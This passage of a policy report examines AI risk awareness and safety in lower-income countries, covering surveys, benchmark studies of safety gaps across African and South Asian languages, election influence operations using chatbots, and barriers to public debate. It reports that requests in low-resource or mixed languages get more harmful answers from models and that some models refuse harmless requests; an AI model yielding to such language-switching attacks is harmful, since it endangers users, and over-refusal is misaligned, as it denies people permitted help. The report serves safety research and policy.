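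People without an opinion account for only a small part of the overall gap. Excluding those who are unsure, about 55% of people in middle-income countries expect fewer jobs, compared with about 71% in high-income countries. This narrows the gap from 19 points to about 16, though the calculation is rough because it uses medians. Many of the people who do have a view may have heard only a little about AI.

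Awareness does not lead to worry everywhere, either. In Singapore 96% of adults know about AI and 77% of those expect it to help the country, even though the International Monetary Fund estimates that 77% of its workers are highly exposed to it. The share who expect it to help is 93% in China and 91% in Viet Nam. Edward Lim, who runs a start-up programme in Viet Nam, told Cave that Vietnamese workers still cost little enough to compete with AI agents, which is a considered reason not to worry. Husan Chahal, an AI risk researcher, gave Cave the less reassuring explanation that many governments, especially in Asia, present AI mainly as a way to develop the economy, so their citizens may have heard a lot about AI but little about its dangers.

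Poorer people also worry a good deal about harms they know from experience. In the 2021 poll, 56% of internet users who found it very difficult to live on their income were very worried about theft of their personal information, compared with 35% of those living comfortably. South Africans who knew little about AI feared scams. People can fear scam calls that use AI without worrying about AI itself.

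These surveys record whether people have heard of AI, but they do not measure AI risk literacy, such as whether people could tell a cloned voice from a real one or know that a bank's software had scored them. In the Melbourne survey, three in five people said they could use AI effectively, while about half said they did not feel they understood it. The questions are mostly about jobs, inequality and accuracy. Pollsters have rarely asked people in lower-income countries about AI-assisted weapons or AI that its developers cannot control, so the answers do not show whether people there dismiss frontier risks as a foreign worry or would share the worry if somebody told them about it.

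## Whether AI fails differently in lower-income countries

People in lower-income countries have less need to study AI's risks for themselves if AI fails in the same way everywhere. If a chatbot that passes its safety tests in California is just as safe in Kano, in northern Nigeria, officials there can rely on the developer's results. But it may be less safe in Kano, for two main reasons. People there may write to it in Hausa, which its developer may barely have tested. They may also use it in clinics and banks that work differently from the ones the testers had in mind.

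### Safety training that is mostly in English

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by showing it examples of such requests paired with refusals. Most of these examples and most of the tests are in English, and developers hope the model will then recognise a dangerous request in any language. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) suggests this may fail because harmful requests in low-resource languages, which have little digital text, are only weakly connected inside the models to the patterns that English safety training creates. The evidence is a correlation, so it does not prove that this weak connection causes the failures.

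Tests of AI models can be limited in individual languages, even though developers often say they have tested in many. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited 21 safety resources in Hausa, Swahili and French and found that the data for a single language often did not support claims of wide coverage.

*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) reviews the consequences. It relies mainly on four studies by Banerjee and various co-authors, so it reflects one group's work. In one study, the researchers put 3,150 harmful or borderline requests to open models, including Llama and Qwen, in ten languages. The models gave far more unsafe answers in non-Latin scripts and in low-resource languages (in this study, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese).

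Another study looked at requests that mixed languages within a sentence, which is common among people who speak Hindi and English. Models gave harmful answers to about 9% of dangerous requests in English and about 69% of those in mixed language. In a third study, after researchers corrected a fact in English, models often still gave the old answer in Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. A company that fixes a mistake after a complaint in English may therefore leave it in place for people who use other languages.

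Two of these studies also tested remedies. Adjusting about 3% of a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, made it safer in all ten languages. Another fix recovered about 80% of the safety lost to language mixing. Developers can therefore close much of the gap without training a new model.

### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

The safety gap between languages used to be very large. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a 2023 test in which researchers got harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 up to 79% of the time in low-resource languages, and less than 15% of the time in languages with plenty of data.

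*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models from several generations in English and African languages. It sorted their answers to harmful requests into refusals, harmful answers and answers that missed the point, usually because the model had misread the request. The table shows results for six of the models, averaged over Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili and Yoruba.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Harmful answer, English | Harmful answer, African languages |
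|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 18% | 40% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 61% | 17% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 83% | 6% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 43% | 14% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 80% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93% | 68% | 5% | 11% |
| Average of all 16 | 78% | 63% | 16% | 17% |

The gap in refusals shrank with each generation of OpenAI's main models, from 38 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to 18 for GPT-4o and 8 for GPT-5.2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 has almost no gap. However, the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, though newer than GPT-4o, has a gap of 38 points, and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, has a gap of 25. Start-ups and ministries with little money have to consider price, so people in poorer countries may often get the models with larger gaps.

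On average, models refused 15 percentage points less often in African languages than in English, but their harmful answers rose by only about one point. Most of the difference came from answers that missed the point, which rose from 6% to 20%. These answers do no direct harm, but they don't show that the model is safe. Among requests that models either refused or carried out, they carried out about 17% in English and 22% in African languages.

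Better understanding can therefore reveal weak safety training. On requests written by Nigerian writers and translated into Amharic, xAI's Grok 4.3 missed the point far less often than Grok 3, but it gave harmful answers 18% of the time, compared with 13% for Grok 3.

These figures are approximate. Akinode and colleagues sorted the answers with an AI model, GPT-4.1, which agreed with the majority of human annotators 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. They also used GPT-5.2 to discard some requests that it refused easily, which makes GPT-5.2 look less safe than it would on an ordinary set. They found no consistent rise in harmful answers when people mixed languages, compared with requests wholly in an African language, whereas the review by Banerjee and colleagues reports a sharp rise with mixed languages.

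*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) supports the split between expensive and cheap models. It tested how safely models responded to harmful and harmless requests in ten African languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 97 out of 100 in those languages and 99 in English. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that people can run on their own computers, scored 32 in the African languages and 76 in English. Another OpenAI model did the scoring, which may have favoured Luna, but the bias would have to be enormous to explain a gap this large.

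Small models often wrote such poor Wolof or Twi that they gave no usable help, and a careless test would record this as a refusal. In another test, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 refused none of the harmful requests in Yoruba. The researchers think that models that give few harmful answers in Yoruba often do so because they misunderstand the requests. However, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash understood the Yoruba requests well and still gave few harmful answers, so a model does not have to become less safe as it gets better at a language.

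Some companies also sell filters, which are separate models that check requests for danger. Nearly half of the filters that Azime and colleagues tested scored 53% or less at telling safe requests from unsafe ones in African languages, where guessing would score about 50%. They then trained their own filter on African data, and it was competitive with models up to 30 times larger. A local company with modest computers could run a filter that small.

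### When English is the less safe language

Some AI models give harmful answers more often in English than in low-resource languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages, and 22 of the configurations gave harmful answers most often in English. Grok models, for example, gave harmful answers to 22% of requests in English and 12% in Bengali. Misunderstanding explains little of this difference, since Grok failed to understand the request in only about 2% of its answers.

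The 22 configurations cover fewer than 22 models, because Zhang and colleagues ran most models at four settings that control how varied the answers are. Sixteen configurations are versions of Grok, four are versions of a DeepSeek model, and two are versions of Claude. The only African language tested was Swahili, which has more digital text than most. Still, the reversal is probably real, because Akinode and colleagues also found that Grok 4 gave more harmful answers in English than in African languages. The reversal means that the size and direction of the gap depend on how each company trained its model, so nobody can predict a model's safety in Hausa from the language alone.

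Models can also be too cautious. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that some refused harmless requests in scripts with little training data, or treated ordinary political topics as dangerous. For a farmer or student, a chatbot that wrongly refuses to help may be a more common problem than one that helps a criminal.

### How many African languages AI models cover

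The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reports that major language models support only 42 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages and consistently cover just four: Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy. These figures, from *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2025), do not describe the major models.

Hussen and colleagues counted the 42 languages mostly in small models, including some built specifically for African languages. The four languages are the ones that every small multilingual model in the review covered. They found no clear documentation of which languages GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and other large models support, so nobody has a reliable count for the chatbots that most people use.

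The real number is almost certainly above four. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 86 out of 100 for language quality across the ten languages that Azime and colleagues tested, which included Oromo, Shona, Twi and Wolof. "Support" is also a loose term, because a model may write a language poorly even if its training data included it. A count of languages is a poor guide to how many people a model serves, since a few languages have tens of millions of speakers while many have only a few thousand.

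Safety tests cover far fewer languages than the models do. The human-checked tests by Akinode and colleagues and by Azime and colleagues together include 12 African languages, all fairly widely spoken. Models probably do better on these tests than they would in smaller languages, for which it is also harder to find people to check the answers.

### The case for testing in African conditions

An AI model could be more dangerous in some places than in others even if it speaks the local language perfectly. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* that this is true of the most serious risks. They think that safety tests depend on assumptions about where people will use a system, and that results from rich countries may not apply where those assumptions are false. They call this the portability gap.

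The main example is health care. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, compared with the 4.45 the World Health Organization says it needs. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

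Staffing can change how many of an AI's mistakes reach patients, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in 20 of every 1,000 consultations. In a well-staffed hospital, doctors check every answer and catch 90% of the mistakes, so 2 patients in 1,000 get the wrong treatment. A nurse working alone in a clinic has time to check only half the answers and catches 90% of the mistakes in those. The nurse stops 9 of the 20 mistakes, and the other 11 reach patients. If the chatbot makes twice as many mistakes in the local language, 22 reach patients.

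A developer could discover the doubling by testing the chatbot in that language. Discovering the rest would require someone to watch how the clinic works and count the mistakes the nurse makes without the chatbot.

Ireri and colleagues, like Singh and Vale, judge a risk by the danger itself and by how vulnerable and exposed people are. Their example is malaria. A global campaign from the 1950s used much the same methods everywhere and eliminated the disease in many regions, but not in Africa. The parasite was a danger everywhere, but African health systems were weaker and more people there were exposed.

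They trace several ways in which AI could cause a disaster in such conditions:

- A wrong recommendation in one essential service could spread to others that depend on it, such as from electricity to hospitals.
- Somebody could use AI to write messages that incite violence between local groups. Radio, text messages and word of mouth would carry them to people who are not online and have no way to check them.
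- A power cut or slow connection could stop a person from stepping in when an AI agent makes a mistake, or disable an early-warning system.
- Somebody could use AI to help make a toxic or biological agent in a country with little oversight of laboratories and few means of treating the victims.

Ireri and colleagues also object that AI companies typically count economic damage as severe or catastrophic only when it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. They calculate that a $200 billion loss would be about 6% of a year's output in the United Kingdom but more than 150% in Kenya. They propose a threshold of 5% of a country's GDP, or thousands of deaths or grave injuries. For São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy, 5% is about $41 million. Even California's legal threshold of $1 billion is more than the country produces in a year. These differences are a good argument for a relative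 measure, whether or not 5% is the right level.

### What Ireri and colleagues concede

They concluded that Africa probably does not have its own forms of misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues something other than what people intended. Developers everywhere use the same training methods and similar designs, so a model that has learned to exploit a loophole in its goal can do so in Lagos or London. African languages and working conditions may expose a fault that was already in the model but that testers elsewhere missed.

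Their framework covers only sudden disasters that would not have happened without AI, and only cases where AI makes an existing danger much worse. They admit that it does not help researchers assess entirely new dangers. It would also exclude a scoring system that refuses loans to market traders, which is Orembo's example of deployment risk, and the mistakes that slowly accumulate in the clinic above. Local tests of "severe" risks would therefore miss much of what local people complain about.

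Testing is also slow and expensive. Local data often do not exist, and by the time researchers have collected them, a ministry may already have bought the system. Ireri and colleagues estimate that a project needing 50 million tokens (chunks of text) would cost up to $6,000 a month with leading commercial models. This looks too high, because 50 million tokens would cost $500 at the $10 per million they quote. But every extra model and language adds to the cost, and computers that can run the largest open models cost $40,000 to $300,000 or more. The researchers suggest using small models to sort the easy cases and sending only the hard ones to expensive models.

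Ireri and colleagues show that conditions differ and explain plausibly how this could matter, but they describe no case in which AI has caused harm on this scale in Africa. This missing evidence is the largest gap. They make a good case for running the tests, but they don't show what the tests would find.

### Election content in Ghana, Kenya and elsewhere

Evidence of deliberate misuse is better, because AI companies publish reports on customers they have banned. OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) describes accounts that supported Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia in Ghana's 2024 presidential election and attacked his opponent, John Mahama. OpenAI linked them to DigitSol, a company with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates. The operators used ChatGPT to write articles for a website that posed as a youth movement called "Empowering Ghana". They also used it to write comments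 in batches of about 30, which they posted under the movement's own social media posts.

Few real people seem to have responded. Many of the movement's Instagram posts had 30 to 32 comments, so OpenAI thinks genuine readers wrote at most two on each. The movement's Instagram account had about 900,000 followers, but more than half also followed the same account about Australian legislation, which suggests that somebody had bought them.

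The evidence on Kenya is thinner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions a pro-government operator who prepared posts meant to look like the views of ordinary Kenyans before the 2027 general election. A commercial network that Anthropic had banned earlier also promoted political figures in Kenya, according to the AI Incident Database. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) reports that the network ran more than a hundred fake social media accounts.

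OpenAI and Anthropic both rate such operations on a scale from 1, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to 6, for the widest reach. The table gives their ratings for Ghana and four other cases.

| Country targeted | Who ran the operation | What they used AI for | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | A commercial company | Articles and comments about the election | 2 |
| Democratic Republic of Congo, among others | A French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
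| Malaysia | A Turkish technology company | Profiling voters and running about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| Bangladesh | One man or woman supporting an opposition party | False news videos for rural viewers | 3 |
| Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking operator | Daily radio scripts and news items | 4 |

The operation with the widest reach used Radio Lengo Songo, a station in Bangui, Central African Republic. Investigators cited by Anthropic say the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, created and funded the station in 2017. The operator had Claude write pro-Russian and anti-French material, which the station broadcast every day. This fits the warning by Ireri and colleagues that AI-generated content can reach people who are not online. In Bangladesh, the operator wrote that the stories should be simple enough for "even village people" to understand.

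Rich countries have the same problem. The French agency also targeted the United States and France, changing its political message to suit each client. Lower-income countries differ mainly in how content reaches people and in whether a newspaper or election commission can expose it quickly.

The reports are incomplete because each company sees only what people do with its own products, and usually loses track of content once a customer takes it elsewhere. Neither company can see what people do with downloaded models. The companies also have an interest in publishing cases they caught, so the low reach of most of the operations they report may not be typical. Even when a company catches misuse, banning the account may not stop the harm. For example, according to TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, one customer had used Claude to build a system that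 monitored about 25 million SIM cards in one country and bypassed a legal requirement for a court order. The system ran on local models, so it kept working after the ban.

### Which risks depend on place

Risks that come from a model's capabilities, such as helping design a dangerous virus or deceiving its testers, vary least from country to country. A small African institute would add little by repeating tests that the British or American institutes already run, unless it checked whether the results hold in other languages.

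A model's answers are safer in some languages than in others, but this gap is shrinking in the best models, and developers can reduce it further. The most useful tests for poorer countries therefore cover the cheap and downloadable models that local companies use, in languages the developers have skipped. Testers should repeat these tests with each new version, since a model that has just become fluent in a language may also have started giving dangerous answers in it.

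The damage an AI mistake causes depends most on where it happens, because places differ in whether a nurse has time to check the advice, whether a rejected borrower can appeal and whether a radio station will correct a false story. Better models will not remove this difference. Nobody has measured how often the same AI tool harms people in rich and poor countries under ordinary use, so the size of the difference is unknown.

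## What stands in the way of local discussion

To find out how often AI harms people in ordinary use, a country needs people who can recognise a harm, describe it safely and get an official to listen. Each step has obstacles. Some are costs, such as the price of mobile data. Others persist because a government or a company benefits when nobody raises the subject.

### Learning about AI's risks

In nine out of ten low-income countries, 5 gigabytes of mobile data a month costs more than 10% of the average income, according to the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025). For the poorest 40% of earners in these countries, it costs about 20% of their income. An international commission set a target of 2%. On average, people in low-income countries spend about 22 times as large a share of their income on mobile data as people in high-income countries (ITU, *Affordability of ICT services*,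 2025).

Five gigabytes is enough for roughly five to ten hours of ordinary video, so a short online course could use up a month's data. Text messages use almost none. High data prices therefore probably steer people towards chat apps and away from longer explanations.

Cost is a bigger barrier to internet use than coverage. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) cites figures showing that about 60% of people in sub-Saharan Africa live within range of a mobile network but do not use mobile internet. The reasons include a lack of money, skills or a suitable phone. South Africa and Mauritania have cut taxes on phones, while other governments still charge sales tax and import duties on them. The median price of a basic mobile data package, adjusted for inflation, fell by about half between 2013 and 2025, and ITU finds that prices are generally lower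 where operators compete more.

People who do get online often follow the news on social media. *Africans are increasingly online* (Sunderland, Torsu and Asunka, 2026) reports a telephone survey by Afrobarometer, an African research network. Between 6 September and 8 November 2024, in each of seven countries, interviewers questioned 1,200 adults who had a mobile phone and used the internet.

| Country | Get news from social media at least a few times a week | Somewhat or very familiar with ways to protect their data | Clicked on an unfamiliar link in the past year |
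|---|---|---|---|
| Angola | 87% | 62% | 49% |
| Benin | 77% | 19% | 27% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 85% | 26% | 35% |
| Kenya | 82% | 34% | 29% |
| Nigeria | 89% | 29% | 27% |
| Senegal | 74% | 22% | 28% |
| Tanzania | 77% | 29% | 21% |
| Average | 82% | 32% | 31% |

The survey asked about online safety in general, not AI. It shows that people regularly see news on social media, but not that social media is their main source of news. It also leaves out everyone who is offline. In Afrobarometer's face-to-face surveys in 38 African countries, only about 60% of adults used the internet.

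About 60% of telephone survey respondents learned about online safety from social media and 62% from friends and family, compared with 29% at work. Many are therefore learning to spot scams partly on the same apps that scammers use. Angolans said they knew the most about protecting themselves, but they were also the most likely to click on unfamiliar links. They may receive more of these links, or they may be overconfident.

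Many languages also lack established words for AI. *AI Literacy in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) describes a series of Yoruba videos whose makers had to invent some. For AI, they joined the Yoruba word for intelligence or wisdom to a word for something made from scratch or locally, often as a substitute. The Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola worked with Kiswahili scholars on a list of technology terms that includes *akili unde* for AI. In This Is Africa's *African identities*, Nyabola explains that borrowing an English word gets people through the conversation but does not build a vocabulary.

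Organisations have responded with glossaries. Google published 100 AI terms in four African languages (Ndichu, 2025, *Google Launches AI Glossary for African Languages*). UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, launched an English–Kiswahili AI dictionary in 2025. It had 109 terms when UNESCO's *Kiswahili* was published, but *Kiswahili* does not report how many people use it. Kiswahili already has more written material than most African languages, and The Week's *Africa’s AI challenge* reports that many others still lack basic tools such as dictionaries and glossaries.

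A lack of technical vocabulary probably hinders public debate less than it hinders technical teaching. People can discuss a phone call in a cloned voice without a word for "neural network". The advanced Yoruba videos covered topics such as graphics chips and transfer learning, which will help a future engineer more than a trader whose loan application a computer has rejected.

Universities could fill some of the gap, but even people in them know little about AI policy. For *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, Aryee, Davies and colleagues (2025) surveyed 156 people online in Ghana, Rwanda, Namibia, Kenya and Zambia, mostly through university networks. About half said that fees and other costs made it hard to take AI courses, and over a third mentioned poor or expensive internet. Nearly half did not know of any programmes, discussions or forums they could join.

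When asked whether their country had a national AI policy or strategy, 69% of respondents were unsure, 17% said no and 14% said yes. Yet about 84% of respondents came from Ghana, Rwanda, Kenya and Zambia, which all had a strategy or a draft policy by July 2025, according to Okolo and Raji. Most respondents were therefore unaware of a document that already existed. The sample is too small and uneven to support comparisons between countries, with nearly 58% of the answers from Ghana and only about six answers from Zambia. But people in university networks, like these respondents, are probably better informed than the general public, which makes the result more worrying.

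More AI courses would not necessarily teach people about risk. Reviews of 24 and 50 national AI strategies, cited in *Education-centered critical policy analysis of AI* (2026), found that governments treat education mainly as a way to produce AI specialists and skilled workers. A student may learn to build a credit-scoring model without discussing what recourse a rejected applicant should have.

### Speaking about them

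People can learn about AI in their spare time, but collecting evidence about its harms usually takes paid work. In *The State of Computer Vision Research in Africa* (2024), 115 African researchers in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, named their greatest barriers. Lack of funding ranked highest, followed by poor access to resources such as computing power. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power.

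Testing other people's models is cheaper than building one, but it still costs money. AI companies charge in US dollars, so a researcher with a grant in Nigerian naira can afford fewer tests whenever the naira falls. Getting useful answers also costs more in low-resource languages, where local testers are needed most.

Many trained people leave lower-income countries. Most of the leading degree programmes in AI are in the United States and the United Kingdom, so students go abroad and some stay there. Okolo (2024), in *Examining AI in Low and Middle-Income Countries*, a report for Germany's Friedrich Naumann Foundation, cites an estimate that 42% of top AI researchers worldwide move abroad to work. That figure includes moves between rich countries, so it does not measure how many people poorer countries lose. The evidence on Africa is less exact. Alayande (2023), in *Generative AI in low-resourced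 contexts*, says that American and European technology companies hire many of the continent's best data scientists.

Emigrants can still take part if somebody asks them. Alayande reports that Nigeria's technology agency called for volunteers at home and abroad to help write the country's AI policy. More than 350 people applied, far more than there were places for, and the agency worked with a team of 63 industry experts. But the call was a narrow remedy, because volunteers need another source of income, and a panel of industry experts is unlikely to include someone who has lost a welfare payment through a computer's mistake.

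Researchers who stay often depend on foreign money. The Gates Foundation gave $2.2 million to a project that recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 African languages, according to African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026), and Google followed with a dataset covering 21. These projects are useful, and better speech data could reduce the language gaps in AI safety. But funders can also shape a country's debate by choosing which topics to pay for. If three foundations offered grants only for speech data, crop diseases and health chatbots, a researcher who wanted to study police cameras would have to change subject or work unpaid, and after a few years the country would have no experts on police cameras.

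*Empowering Africa* (2024) describes development aid as having a "pivotal role" in shaping AI policy on the continent and treats this as an opportunity. Foreign money can pay for work that few governments would fund, such as Afrobarometer's survey question about how free Africans feel to criticise their governments. Afrobarometer lists about 20 funders, mostly from outside Africa, so it can probably risk displeasing one of them, but a small organisation with a single grant cannot. Foreign money can also disappear, and Asunka and English, in *Connected and Concerned*, mention growing gaps in investment because of cuts in foreign aid.

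Women have less access to the discussion than men. ITU found no progress in closing the gender gap in internet use in its 2025 data. Only 36% of respondents to Aryee and colleagues' survey were women, which the researchers think may partly reflect the professional networks they used to find people. A debate among the people who are easiest to reach would therefore miss many women, whose online safety habits and concerns can differ from men's. In the Afrobarometer survey, men were more likely to use antivirus software (35% against 26%), while women were more careful about unfamiliar links. In most of the countries in the Restless Development survey, young women were more worried about AI than young men.

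Fear keeps other people quiet. Majorities feel "completely" free to say what they think in only 13 of 38 African countries, according to Afrobarometer's *Demand for civic space holds strong across Africa as supply wanes* (2026), and people feel less free than they did a decade ago. Okolo reports that African governments have rapidly bought AI surveillance tools and used them in ways that invade privacy and target vulnerable groups. This makes state surveillance harder to discuss than other AI risks. Customers of a lending app can complain about it in a WhatsApp group with little danger, but activists who use one to organise against police cameras have to consider whether the police can find out who is in it.

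In Zambia, two laws on cybersecurity and cybercrime increase this fear. Parliament passed them in April 2025, and the authorities have used them to restrict online speech and arrest political opponents, according to Human Rights Watch's *Zambia summit on human rights technology effectively canceled* (2026). Zambia's association of lawyers asked the High Court to strike down parts of the cybercrime law, and the case was still pending in May 2026.

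### Being heard by officials

Officials may not act on a well-documented complaint even if they have nothing to hide. Okolo points out that many governments cannot write detailed AI rules because they are busy with poverty, infrastructure and climate change. Ministers also have a political reason to put investment first, because they can publicise a new data centre and its cost, while nobody notices a scandal that a careful contract prevented. The evidence that ministries do this is mostly indirect, such as the emphasis on skilled workers in national strategies and Otieno's account of planning meetings in Kenya.

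Technology companies, whose working norms other countries already have to accept, are well placed to advise these ministries. They also take part earlier, when people are deciding what to discuss. Google wrote one of the glossaries, for example, and Microsoft paid for the survey by Aryee and colleagues, which dealt mainly with courses, jobs and links between universities and industry.

This does not show that either company controlled the content. Respondents to the Microsoft-funded survey asked for stronger data-protection laws and fairness audits of AI systems. But companies can pay for research and send staff to every meeting, while a consumer group may have one volunteer who follows AI, so officials could hear mostly from companies even if nobody intends it.

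The way a ministry consults the public can also hinder local discussion. If it publishes a 60-page draft in English and allows three weeks for comments, a bank's lawyers can reply within days. An association of market traders that meets once a month and works in Twi, a Ghanaian language, may learn of the draft only after the deadline. The Afrobarometer survey avoids the language problem by interviewing people face to face in the language they choose. A ministry could do the same, although this costs more than putting a document online.

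Meetings abroad exclude people more directly. RightsCon, a large yearly conference on technology and human rights, took place in Costa Rica in 2023. Human Rights Watch reports that officials there denied entry to more than 300 participants who had applied for visas on arrival, most of them from the "Global South". Some campaigners stayed away from the UN's 2024 Internet Governance Forum in Saudi Arabia because they feared surveillance and reprisals.

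### The conference that Zambia stopped

In 2023 Access Now, the campaign group that runs the RightsCon conference, promised to bring it back to Africa. It chose Lusaka, the capital of Zambia, for May 2026, signed an agreement with the technology ministry and arranged a process for electronic visas. More than 2,600 people planned to attend in person and 1,100 online, from over 150 countries, according to Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026). In March the ministry welcomed the conference as consistent with Zambia's development agenda.

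On 27 April, eight days before the opening, the ministry telephoned Access Now to say that Chinese diplomats were putting pressure on the government because Taiwanese campaigners planned to attend. State media announced the next evening that the government had postponed the conference, which in practice cancelled it. Access Now says it learned informally that the conference could go ahead if it moderated certain topics and excluded some groups, including the Taiwanese, in person and online, but it refused to do so.

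Human Rights Watch could not verify China's role. One of its Zambian sources, the academic Sishuwa Sishuwa, suggested a domestic motive, since the delegates might have drawn attention to arrests of government critics shortly before the August election. Both explanations could be true. Officially, the government said it needed more information about the conference's themes, so by its own account the subject matter was part of the problem.

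### Obstacles that money cannot remove

Access Now had a venue, a visa process and more than a year of planning behind it when the conference collapsed, and extra money would not have saved the event. The case helps distinguish obstacles caused by poverty from those caused by somebody's interest in preventing discussion.

Money could remove much of the first kind of obstacle by paying for cheaper data, translators, university posts and travel grants. Nobody gains much from keeping rural Malawians unaware of voice cloning. Phone taxes are a partial exception because governments benefit from them, but a finance minister who wants the revenue is not trying to prevent debate.

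Dependence on funders is harder to classify. A larger grant on the same theme makes a researcher more dependent, but even a smaller one reduces that dependence if the researcher can spend it on any subject. Who chooses the topic therefore matters more than the amount. Company influence is also hard to classify, because a ministry needs both the money for independent advice and the willingness to listen to it.

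Funding helps least with surveillance and reprisals, and it can make them worse if a government spends its AI budget on cameras. Countering them takes courts, journalists and foreign partners that can impose consequences on those who silence people. Human Rights Watch wants conferences like RightsCon held in countries whose governments welcome debate on human rights. That would protect the programme, but participants from poorer countries would depend on getting visas, as they did in Costa Rica.

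## Whether awareness work changes what people know and think

Several organisations in lower-income countries run awareness work on AI despite these obstacles. They usually count attendance and what participants produced, but seldom test what participants learned. The best evidence on teaching comes from trials about false news in India and Pakistan, where brief lessons mostly failed and longer ones did better.

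### What organisers do and what they count

Fellowships reach few people and teach them a lot. The ILINA Program in Nairobi planned to pay each of its junior researchers $12,000, according to *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, its appeal on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects. ILINA says there that it has helped talented Africans into leading fellowships and AI governance organisations, but it gives no numbers. The program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* listed topics including how to make governments in the "Global South" more concerned about existential risk. A later list, *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, includes turning test results and other evidence into advice for African policymakers.

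Condor Camp, an AI safety camp for people from South African universities, surveyed participants before and after, according to its organisers' report on Manifund. Beforehand, 15 of the 25 participants (60%) named a lack of knowledge as a barrier to working on AI safety, and afterwards 8 did. The organisers also reported a 12% increase in career goals related to AI safety, which is probably three people. Participants may have felt less ignorant without knowing much more, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show what such motivated students would have learned on their own. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* mentions more than 80 guests at the closing event of another fellowship, in Cape Town.

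Public councils try to speak for people who do not sit on them. The Samawati Collective's new Africa Public Interest AI Council has members from journalism, governance, open technology, language AI, data infrastructure and financial technology. They will meet every quarter for two years and advise philanthropists on what to fund, Capital FM reports. The council promises to decide its own positions and publish them. It began only in October 2026, so it has no results yet. Its stated task is to judge whether AI in Africa widens public participation and shares prosperity, which would not show whether the council's discussions had taught anyone anything.

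Other organisers work through existing communities, so they don't have to find an audience. Africa Wiki Women, a network of women who write for Wikipedia and related projects, signed a partnership in September 2026 with the Global Index on Responsible AI, which scores countries on their AI policies and practices. Diff, the Wikimedia movement's blog, reports that 98 people attended a roundtable with the index's staff. Volunteers also wrote one new English Wikipedia article, improved 16 and translated three into Hausa. One Hausa article describes the index and the others cover the AI industries of China and Italy, so none of the three is mainly about harm to Hausa speakers. Wikipedia publishes how often people open each page, so the partners could at least check whether people read the translations.

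Theatre can reach people who don't attend policy seminars. *ADAM & AI*, which ran in South Africa from 28 October to 1 November 2026, follows a lonely young man whose AI assistant gradually gains influence over his decisions. According to the South African State Theatre's *ADAM AND AI* (2026), its writer and director, Xolani Lowrance Nhlapo, calls the play an invitation to look at ourselves, not a warning against technology. In the Kenyan play *2057 Dystopia*, the audience decides at three points what a character does next, according to a review in HapaKenya (2025). Nobody has reported what either audience learned. The Kenyan company could record the votes each night, although people may choose whatever makes the better story.

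### Which messages Americans found most compelling

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which short messages about AI risks would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

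In October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States each answered 15 questions online. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. People saw each message about three times on average, alongside different messages. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and rarely as the least.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Warnings about weapons did moderately well, and existential risk scored lowest overall. Trippenbach and colleagues say existential risk was the weakest theme in every group, but among people aged 18 to 24 it ranked fourth of six in their detailed results. The mental-health average was low largely because one message about an AI therapist was badly received.

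The method makes people rank messages, so it shows which ones they find more compelling but not how many people each one persuades. It also doesn't measure whether people later sign anything. In the researchers' own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to jobs as a political issue, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

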